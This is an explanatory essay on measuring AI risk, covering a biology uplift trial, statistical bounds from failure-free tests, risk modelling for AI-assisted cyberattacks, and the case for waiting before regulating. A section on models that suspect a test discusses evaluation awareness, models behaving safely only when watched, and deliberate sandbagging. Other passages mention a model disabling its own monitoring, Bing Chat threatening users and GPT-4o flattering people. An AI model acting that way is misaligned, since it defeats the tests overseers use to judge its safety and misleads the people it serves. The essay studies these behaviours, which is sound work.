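An uplift trial measures the risk of harm more directly than a benchmark does, because it tests what people manage to do with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a real biology laboratory, which ran from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

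Participants in both groups worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goals. The people judging the results did not know who had used AI, and the researchers had registered their main question in advance, so they could not later switch to one that made the results look better.

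That question was how many people would complete the three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval is also very wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

The secondary results look somewhat better for the models:

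- The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though no single difference was statistically significant when everyone was counted.
- The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. Among the people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 80% to 63%, which was significant.
- The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner.
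- When the researchers split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group had completed 21 of them.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in one statistical model. Their best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). An analysis chosen afterwards deserves less weight than one registered beforehand, but this one makes better use of the data.

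The trial's main weakness was its statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and planned for 90% power. But so few people succeeded that the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and 73% power to detect a tripling.

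The result is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against a modest one. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and models have improved a lot since. But a real attacker would also have to get materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out.

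The trial also shows why exam scores can mislead. The models often gave wrong technical details for one of the core tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because physical skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

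### Rare failures

Some dangers depend more on how often a model does something than on whether it can. A company might give its model 1,000 chances to help with a crime or to disable its own monitoring, and find that it never does. The model could still fail many times in wider use.

Suppose the model fails with probability *p* each time, and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The highest *p* that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one that would give a clean result 5% of the time:

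$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.003$$

If a model completes 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3 million failures. The true number could be zero, but the tests cannot show that. As a rule of thumb, the bound is 3 divided by the number of clean tests, so a company would need about 3 billion tests without a failure to limit expected failures to one in a billion uses.

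*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to learn more from a small sample. A model's answers vary, so the same question may get a safe reply 999,999 times and a dangerous one once. The researchers estimate the probability of a dangerous reply to each question without waiting for one to occur. When the dangerous reply is an exact piece of text, they can calculate its probability from the probabilities the model assigns to each next word. They can therefore estimate a risk of one in ten billion for a question that has never been seen to produce a dangerous reply.

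Most questions carry almost no risk, so the few riskiest ones matter most. As people ask more questions, the riskiest one is likely to be more dangerous, and researchers found that this risk grows in a regular way. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10¹⁰ chance of a dangerous answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁷ chance. The exponent has shrunk by 30%, from 10 to 7. If it keeps shrinking at that rate with every tenfold increase in questions, it will be 4.9 for 10,000 questions, 3.4 for 100,000 and 2.4 for a million. The riskiest of a million questions would then get a dangerous answer about once in 250 tries. These numbers are illustrative, and the real method fits the trend to several of the riskiest questions rather than two points.

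The method predicted several kinds of bad behaviour quite well, including help with making dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many questions as the researchers had tested. That is a large improvement on simple counting, but it extends a test of 1,000 questions only to a million, a thousandth of a billion. The forecast also assumes that later questions resemble the ones in the test, which is no longer true if an attacker invents a new way to trick the model.

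### Models that suspect a test

The calculations for rare failures all assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. If a model behaves safely only when it detects a test, it will pass every test it detects, and running more of those tests won't reveal how it behaves in real use.

AI models can increasingly tell when they may be being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, tested an earlier Claude model, the model mentioned the possibility of a test so often that Apollo decided the results could not provide reliable evidence of how well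 aligned it was.

Considering that a situation might be a test is different from being sure of it, and a model may do both and still behave just as it would anyway. The 96% figure is therefore no evidence that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. But it makes a clean result much harder to interpret. Imagine a model that has this suspicion in 960 out of 1,000 tests and would misbehave only without it. The 960 tests then tell us nothing about the danger, and the upper bound has to come from the remaining 40:

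$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.07$$

The bound rises from 0.3% to about 7%, which would allow more than 70 million failures in a billion uses where the model suspects nothing. The model may also have had the suspicion in the other 40 tests without showing it, in which case there would be no bound.

Anthropic's forecasting method has the same weakness, because it would extend a trend in the model's test behaviour. So do capability evaluations, because a model that suspects it is being tested might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The most direct remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary use. Casper and Mindermann also suggest watching for suspicious behaviour during tests and designing evaluations that are harder to game, but they say nobody knows how well future models will recognise even a well-designed test.

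### Which measurements researchers want most

The Singapore Consensus names three research areas that developments over the past year have made critical, though it does not rank its priorities in order. Of the three, the one most concerned with measurement is evaluating and controlling systems that resist oversight. Casper and Mindermann want evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being evaluated. They also want ways to check the AI systems that companies now use to supervise other AI systems, including in safety tests.

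For biological weapons, they ask for more uplift studies and practical thresholds for how much uplift is too much. This is urgent because some developers are close to releasing models that anyone can download and modify, and these models are about as capable as ones whose makers cannot rule out a high risk of biological misuse. For cyberattacks, they want harder tests. They think better evaluations of dangerous capabilities could be critical within several months. Hong and colleagues took about that long to get from their last laboratory session to a published result.

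Casper and Mindermann think research on AI's effects across society is greatly neglected, partly because those effects are so spread out. They also say no established method can give a high-confidence estimate of the worst a model might do.

Outside testers also need better access. Ideally, Casper and Mindermann would like testers to be able to examine a model thoroughly without being able to copy it, and without the developer knowing exactly which tests they ran. This would keep a company from training its model to pass those particular tests, whether on purpose or by accident. The basic methods exist, but someone still has to build the systems and decide how much access each kind of test requires.

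## Building a risk estimate from measured parts

A risk model connects a measured hazard to a probability of harm through a chain or network of steps, each with its own probability or size. Researchers can estimate the steps one at a time and then combine the estimates, which is easier than guessing the probability of the whole disaster. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment.

### The Reactor Safety Study

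In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of these methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. There had been too few serious reactor accidents to estimate that probability by counting them. But pumps, valves and generators fail often enough that engineers knew their rough failure rates, so the Reactor Safety Study worked out which combinations of these small failures would melt a reactor's core.

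They used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward each time a safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back to its causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if the power fails. Each pump fails 1% of the time and the power 0.1% of the time, so the fault tree gives a probability of about

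$$0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.0011$$

If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, the event tree then gives one meltdown in about 900,000 years.

That calculation assumes the pumps fail independently. If they stand in the same basement and one pump failure in ten comes from a flood that disables both, they will fail together about once in 1,000 times instead of once in 10,000, even though each pump's failure rate is unchanged. This nearly doubles the chance of losing emergency cooling.

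The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis approved of the general method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and thought the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. The study had ranked small leaks and human error as greater risks than the huge pipe bursts that regulators had worried about most. It was a better guide to which failures mattered than to how often a reactor would melt down. Regulators went back to the method after the accident, and engineers now use it routinely to find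 the weak points of a plant.

A tree includes only the accidents its makers thought of. This works for a reactor but much less well for a general-purpose AI model, because nobody can list all its possible failures in advance. Such a model can also give a wrong answer that looks right, and its developers often cannot explain why. Risk models for AI therefore work best for harms that follow a familiar course, such as a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

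### Multiplying the steps

Take an invented cyberattack that criminals attempt 200 times a year. It has four steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and a successful attack does $1 million of damage. The expected loss per year is

$$200 \times 0.5^4 \times \$1\text{ million} = \$12.5\text{ million}$$

If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the expected loss becomes $25.9 million. Each rate rises by a fifth, so the four increases together multiply the expected loss by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07. If defenders instead cut each rate to 40%, the expected loss falls to $5.1 million.

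These calculations treat the steps as independent, like the pumps in separate rooms, but an attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the next. Suppose half the attempts come from skilled criminals who succeed at each step 70% of the time, and half from unskilled ones who succeed 30% of the time. The average is still 50% per step, but the expected loss is about twice as high, because the skilled group gets through all four steps much more often.

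| Attackers | Average success per step | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| All succeed 50% of the time | 50% | $12.5 million |
| All succeed 60% of the time | 60% | $25.9 million |
| Half succeed 70% of the time, half 30% | 50% | $24.8 million |
| The same, after AI raises the unskilled half to 50% | 60% | $30.3 million |
| The same, after AI raises the skilled half to 90% | 60% | $66.4 million |

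In the last two rows, AI raises the average success rate by the same ten percentage points. The loss grows to about 1.2 times its original size if AI helps the unskilled attackers, and to 2.7 times if it helps the skilled ones. A trial that measured only the average uplift per step could not distinguish the two cases. The example also keeps the number of attempts fixed, although AI's main effect on unskilled attackers might be to increase their number.

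A modeller can account for dependence by estimating how often attackers succeed at each step given that they have passed all the earlier ones. In the mixed group, these rates are 50%, 58%, 64% and 67% for the four steps, because skilled attackers make up a growing share of those who remain. Multiplying the four rates gives the correct chance that an attacker passes every step. An expert who forgets to account for the earlier steps and answers 50% each time will estimate the loss at half its true size.

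### From a scenario to a number

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of calculation into a six-step method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit, and want AI to have numerical limits like those in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft.

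The first step is to choose what to model. Murray and colleagues describe a cyberattack by its attacker, target and method. Combining standard lists of each gives 560 possibilities, so they keep only those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. They exclude, for example, an amateur hacker attacking a well-guarded defence site.

Next they break each scenario into four factors: the number of groups that attempt the attack, the number of attempts each group makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. They divide the chance of success into smaller steps, some of which have alternatives. If an attacker can try both a fake email that works 30% of the time and a software flaw that works 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. More detail makes each question easier to answer, but it can leave out routes that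 an expert would have allowed for when answering a broader question. A full model would include some probability that the attack succeeds by a route nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity, so their totals are too low if such routes exist.

The third step is to estimate the baseline, which is the risk without AI. The researchers use incident reports and other historical figures, and an expert in the field reviews each model. To test this review, they falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he would notice a badly wrong number, but he could still miss one that looked plausible.

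The researchers then choose indicators of what an AI system can do, mostly benchmarks, because these are cheap to repeat on every new model, while an uplift trial is expensive and soon out of date. They want benchmarks with realistic tasks that the best models still often fail, and they rank these tasks by difficulty.

### Asking the experts

No data show how a benchmark score changes the odds of a real break-in, so the fifth step relies on expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from specialists. Typically, experts are told the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve and asked to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the system is to succeed at a given step of the attack. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Researchers can then interpolate between these answers to get a rough estimate for a model that doesn't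 exist yet.

Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first works alone and gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within that range. The group then meets to discuss the differences, and everyone answers again in private. Having experts state their own confidence, instead of asking everyone for a 90% range, helps reduce overconfidence. The process can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model.

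The last step combines the answers. The team turns each expert's range for a probability into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve that stays between 0 and 1. Its height at a probability *p* is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

where *a* and *b* set its shape. If an expert's best guess is 50% and she is 80% confident that the truth lies between 30% and 70%, a curve with *a* = *b* = 5 fits her answer almost exactly.

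Numbers of attacks and amounts of damage have no natural upper limit, so for these the team uses a stretched version of the curve, known as a PERT distribution. Its mean is

$$\frac{\text{lowest} + 4 \times \text{most likely} + \text{highest}}{6}$$

If the damage from an attack is most likely to be $0.5 million but could be anything from $0.2 million to $10 million, the mean is about $2 million. The small chance of a very costly attack makes the mean four times the most likely value.

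A Monte Carlo simulation then draws one value at random from each curve, calculates the expected loss and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution gives, for example, the probability that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year.

Dependence matters here too, because experts can be wrong about every step in the same direction. Suppose the curve for a 50% step applies to all four steps of the invented attack. If the computer draws a value for each step separately, the average loss stays at $12.5 million. If it uses one draw for all four steps, to reflect attackers being better or worse at everything than the expert thought, the average rises to $19.6 million, because high draws raise the loss by more than low draws reduce it. Murray and colleagues capture part of this effect by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, which keeps an optimist's answers together, but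 they still draw each of that expert's values separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, much the same team (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to AI-assisted hacking. They built nine models of attacks, ranging from amateurs sending fake emails to a powerful state spying on another. They based the steps on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Every model measures harm as economic damage in dollars.

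The indicators come from two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench consists of puzzles from hacking competitions, and each puzzle's difficulty is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither tests social engineering (tricking people), although several of the modelled attacks depend on it.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Even one risk model needed 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine worked only on the model of a ransomware attack against small companies. For the other eight risk models, the team had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

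In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected loss was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal money or passwords. The expected loss was significantly higher still for an AI system that could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. AI has improved so much since autumn 2025 that this second case is probably more relevant now. No single factor explained most of the increase across the nine models. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attackers, and in others it increased each attack's chance of success or the loss it caused.

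Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a powerful state and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' reason was that AI tools of the time could mislead a skilled team and slow it down. But part of the fall probably came from the method, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. In the PERT example, cutting the highest possible damage from $10 million to $1 million lowers the mean from about $2 million to about $0.5 million, even though the most likely damage stays the same. A model can therefore show a lower risk because an estimator forgot about the rare expensive cases.

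The ransomware model lets us compare estimates from human experts with estimates from experts simulated by AI. The AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in total risk that the human experts expected was in some cases more than ten times what the AI's estimates implied. A few extreme possibilities raised the human experts' average so much that more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes fell below it.

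This gap makes the size of the effect in the other eight models very uncertain, because they rely on an estimator that gave much lower estimates than people did in the one scenario where the two were compared. The people may have been wrong as well. One of the nine people gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard tasks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can already help to compare risks and decide which defences to work on first.

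### Networks instead of chains

Most AI companies still use capability thresholds rather than risk estimates to decide when to act. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many of these thresholds depend on vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". A few are more precise. For example, the AI company Magic set one at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new software flaws or break critical infrastructure. OpenAI once proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key hacking tasks, but later dropped the figure.

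Jackson and colleagues propose replacing such wording with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and how they affect each other's probabilities. Each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written emails, and each arrow shows that one variable affects the probabilities of another. A final node could show how likely the overall risk is to be low, medium, high or intolerable. When someone enters new evidence at any node, a computer updates the probabilities at all the others.

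They illustrate the idea with phishing. In an experiment they cite, 54% of people clicked on links in emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing emails. Suppose AI writes half of all the phishing emails that reach a company's staff. The staff will click on 33% of them overall. The network can also reason backwards from a click to its likely cause:

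$$P(\text{AI wrote it} \mid \text{click}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.54}{0.5 \times 0.54 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.82$$

The risk model can also include nodes for defences. In the same experiment, an AI model detected about 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. If an email filter did as well in daily use, the share of AI-written phishing emails that led to a click would fall from 54% to about 1.5%. The risk would then depend far more on whether companies install such a filter than on how well AI writes.

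Murray and colleagues also draw their models as Bayesian networks, but in practice these are mostly chains of steps that end in a sum of money. A chain is easier to fill in, and it gives a figure that an insurer or regulator can compare with other losses. But their cyber models leave out how defenders will react and assume that attackers can get around the safeguards on AI models. Jackson's network can include both defenders' reactions and the effect of safeguards. It can also show which change, such as a better filter or a more persuasive model, would affect the final result most.

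Jackson and colleagues have not yet filled in the network with enough evidence to estimate any risk, and doing so would be a lot of work. If a node depends on five others with four possible states each, someone must supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations. The arrows also cannot form a loop, so a basic network cannot show attackers and defenders responding to each other over time.

### What the models leave out

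Jackson and Murray, who led the two projects, have since helped write *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts and describes weaknesses in their methods. They point out that the number of possible connections between parameters grows much faster than the number of parameters. With *n* parameters there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a model with five has 10 pairs and a model with ten has 45. Most current models treat all their parameters as independent. This is rarely justified, since an AI system good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But estimating 45 correlations from very little data could add more error than it removes, which is an argument for keeping models small.

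The baseline risk without AI is also becoming harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues could estimate it for cyberattacks because most of their statistics came from before criminals used AI widely. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, fewer attacks will happen without it, and public databases of software flaws usually do not record whether AI played a part. Uplift trials may then be the only way to measure the difference AI makes.

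A risk model may also leave out some possible attacks, which is why Jackson and colleagues think many current estimates are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound can be enough to justify a new defence, but it cannot show that a model is safe to release. The simulations show how unsure the experts are about the average yearly loss, but not how likely an exceptionally bad year is.

Checking the results is the hardest part, because no AI catastrophe has happened to compare them with, and the model is meant to help prevent one. Researchers can still check some of the model's parts. Hong and colleagues, for example, had expected about 2.9 times as many people without AI to finish the core tasks in their biology trial as actually did. If a risk model overestimated each of four steps by that much, its total would be about 70 times too high. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

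Some predictions can be tested in the real world. One of the ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more attacks in which it both steals and locks a company's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. Even then, the cause would be hard to prove, because AI, criminals and defences all change at once. Still, a prediction that attacks will rise tenfold is much easier to prove wrong than one that they will rise "significantly".

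### Why build one anyway

Building a risk model forces people to write down their assumptions, which helps even if nobody trusts the final number. Suppose two analysts put the expected loss from the invented attack at $30 million and $66 million. They can see from the model that one expects AI to help mostly unskilled criminals and the other expects it to help skilled ones, whereas with only the totals they could do little except argue about who is the better judge. They could then test their assumptions by giving the same AI system to beginners and professionals.

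A written list of assumptions also makes it easier to notice when one stops being true. Jackson and colleagues suggest recording the evidence for each assumption and updating the model when something important changes, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, instead of only once a year. They also suggest building several models with different structures. Two models' estimates of annual damage may differ by a factor of ten, yet both may show that email filters would prevent more of it than staff training. A company deciding what to buy could use that ranking.

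This is a good reason to build the models, but it doesn't make their totals reliable. A precise figure can give false confidence, especially when a detailed model rests on a few weak guesses. Modellers can check for this by varying one guess at a time across its plausible range. If the preferred defence stays the same, the weak guess does little harm. If the result changes from safe to dangerous, that guess needs better evidence before anyone should use the estimate to approve a release.

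### What the EU Code requires

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already agree to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced models. The Code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It calls for "state of the art" methods but does not specify which methods qualify, and Jackson and colleagues say that experts have not agreed on this either. One company could spend months questioning specialists while another filled in a chart of low, medium and high risks. Each could argue that it had complied, and a regulator would have no good way to compare their estimates.

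Some of the workshop's participants wanted developers to build at least the basic risk models, since they know their systems best, and outside evaluators to challenge those models with independent information. Jackson and colleagues add that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer. They also want legal protection for companies that report a danger in good faith before they have a fix, because companies otherwise have a reason to keep quiet.

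Even a very good estimate would not settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson and colleagues treat this as a question for society rather than statisticians. The people who would lose their savings or their water supply in an AI-assisted attack mostly have no say in whether a company releases the model, and public opinion can take years to change the rules.

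## Whether to wait for better measurements before acting

When an estimate of a risk is rough, a government or company can act on it or wait for a better one. The argument for waiting holds only if present estimates are too imprecise to guide action, research can improve them in time, and delay would do less harm than mistaken action. If research cannot improve the estimates before the danger arrives, for instance, waiting gains nothing, however rough they are.

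Versions of the argument for waiting come up often in debates about AI law. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047 and wrote that any approach had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both men and replies that waiting can make the missing evidence harder to get.

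### Are the estimates too rough to use?

How precise an estimate has to be depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million. It is worth buying if the loss is more than 5% likely, because 5% of $200 million is $10 million. As with the billion-dollar safety programme in the earlier example, people with very different estimates can agree to buy it if all their estimates are above that threshold. Two people with similar estimates, such as 2% and 10%, can still disagree, because only the second estimate justifies buying it.

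Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from far below 1% to tens of percent. That range is too wide to settle whether governments should ban the training of larger models, because a ban would give up a large part of AI's benefits. Governments can still decide on measures that impose little burden without a more precise estimate. Requiring developers to register their frontier models with a government, for example, would only add some paperwork, so even a very small chance that it helps prevent a disaster would justify it.

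Existing evidence also has a bias that better statistics will not remove. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers study what they can measure. They can easily test whether a chatbot insults a particular group, but not how it will change a society over ten years. A harm that has never happened leaves no data, which people can mistake for safety. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. The calculation used for clean AI tests shows that nine successful flights could not rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

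A gap in the data is compatible with the risks of AI being either higher or lower than people think. Narayanan and Kapoor had reasons to suspect that extinction estimates are too high.

### Can research sharpen them in time?

Research on the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons has struggled to keep up with new models. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

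Another reason the speed of AI development is hard to measure in time is that a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it added that this had already happened.

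Sometimes the evidence exists but outsiders cannot get it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the cause, so other researchers could have waited years without learning more.

Research can move fairly fast when researchers have good access. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reported that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That estimate is useful, since outsiders could previously do little more than guess. METR could make it because Anthropic let its researchers in, and a government that only waits cannot make other companies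 do the same.

### Does delay cost less than a mistake?

A rule adopted by mistake may slow the development of a medicine, drive small companies out of business or stay in force long after people know it does not work. Waiting is also a mistake if the harm arrives first, and a more serious one if nobody can undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and which their developers cannot recall. If a study finds such a model dangerous only after its release, the developer can no longer withhold it. Holding the model back for three months would have meant going without its benefits for those months.

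Whether waiting is better than acting now depends on how much harm can occur during the wait and how easily people can reverse either choice. A worked example can include both factors.

### What a study is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. The same safeguard costs 10 and fully prevents a loss of 200. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, never buying the safeguard leads to an average loss of 20, compared with the 10 spent by buying it now.

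A perfect study would show whether the danger is real, and the buyer would then pay for the safeguard only if it was. If the study took no time, the average cost would be 10% of 10, or 1, so the study would be worth 9. But some of the loss may fall before the study ends. If that share is *f*, waiting costs on average

$$0.1 \times (10 + 200f)$$

This is 3 if a tenth of the loss can occur during the wait and 11 if half can. Waiting is better than buying the safeguard immediately as long as less than 45% of the loss can occur during the wait.

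Running the safeguard during the study is often better than either option. Suppose that this costs 2, and that the other 8 is due only if the safeguard has to stay. The buyer pays 2 for certain and has a 10% chance of paying 8 more, for an average of 2.8.

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never buy the safeguard | 20 |
| Wait for the study, if half the loss can fall meanwhile | 11 |
| Buy the whole safeguard now | 10 |
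| Wait for the study, if a tenth of the loss can fall meanwhile | 3 |
| Run the safeguard during the study, then stop if the danger is unreal | 2.8 |

Waiting without protection is better than using the temporary safeguard only if less than 9% of the loss could occur during the study. The temporary safeguard does well because the buyer can stop paying for it. If the buyer had to pay the full 10 at the start, the study would save nothing.

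Real tests are not perfect. Imagine a free and instant test that never gives a false alarm but misses half of real dangers. If it finds the danger, the buyer should get the safeguard. If it finds nothing, the probability falls from 10% to only

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 5.3\%$$

which is still above the 5% at which the safeguard pays for itself. The buyer should get it whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. A test that caught 80% of real dangers would be worth 5.2, because a clean result would lower the probability to about 2% and the buyer could reasonably go without.

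The test that misses the danger half the time is useful to someone who starts out more sceptical. Someone who puts the danger at 3% would not buy the safeguard, and her expected loss would be 6. If she took the test and bought the safeguard only if it found something, her expected loss would fall to 3.15. Sceptics therefore have good reason to pay for tests that can find a danger, even unreliable ones. People who are worried need tests good enough to rule it out, and AI evaluations are much weaker at ruling out danger than at finding it.

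### Choices that cannot be undone

Economists have studied this kind of decision since at least 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. An owner who waits can still build next year, but once she builds she cannot restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher showed that, even if she does not mind taking risks, leaving the land alone is worth more than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests, because she can still use whatever she learns.

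In 2024, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In their model, society gradually learns how harmful a technology is, and may be unable to give it up everywhere if a disaster happens. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster as a disaster comes to seem less likely. If the damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can call for slower adoption, because a disaster would do more harm.

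Joshua Gans reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year by changing the assumption about how people learn. If people discover harms only by using AI, slow adoption also slows learning. It can then be better to adopt AI quickly and fix problems as they appear, especially if people can easily stop using it.

Both results are useful, but for different harms. Only wide use showed how badly the April 2025 version of GPT-4o flattered people, and OpenAI could withdraw it. Nobody should find out this way whether a model helps terrorists start a pandemic. Gans's argument is a good reason to release an ordinary chatbot feature without years of study, but a poor reason to publish the weights of a model that may help with biological weapons.

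### The same argument, applied to building AI

People usually cite the need for better measurements as a reason to delay regulation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has in effect applied the same argument to AI companies. In 2025 he demanded that they calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligent AI before they build it. He was following the example of the physicist Arthur Compton, who is said to have supported the first nuclear test, in July 1945, only after a calculation showed that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, as some scientists had feared.

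Tegmark and his co-authors named the probability of losing control the "Compton constant" in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They give Compton's estimate as less than 3 in 100,000 and call the story apocryphal. Other tellings put the figure at about 3 in a million.

The three premises also apply to postponing the model. Developers cannot give a precise probability that they will keep control, research might provide one, and a delay would do less harm than losing control permanently. Anyone who accepts this argument for postponing a law needs to explain why it does not also justify postponing the model.

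Research to measure the risk might never finish. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk using nuclear physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a superintelligent system would do. Tegmark and his co-authors propose to estimate the probability from how well weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, but they would first need to test this in more realistic settings. If companies had to prove a risk below 3 in 100,000, they probably could not build superintelligence for a long time. Some people would welcome that delay, but the requirement would be a ban in practice, and its supporters should defend it as one.

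Dario Amodei raises another objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the picture of AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. The chance of losing control of an AI system depends on its training, its safeguards and how quickly its developers move, whereas no safety policy could have changed whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. "Compton constant" is therefore a misleading name for the chance of losing control.

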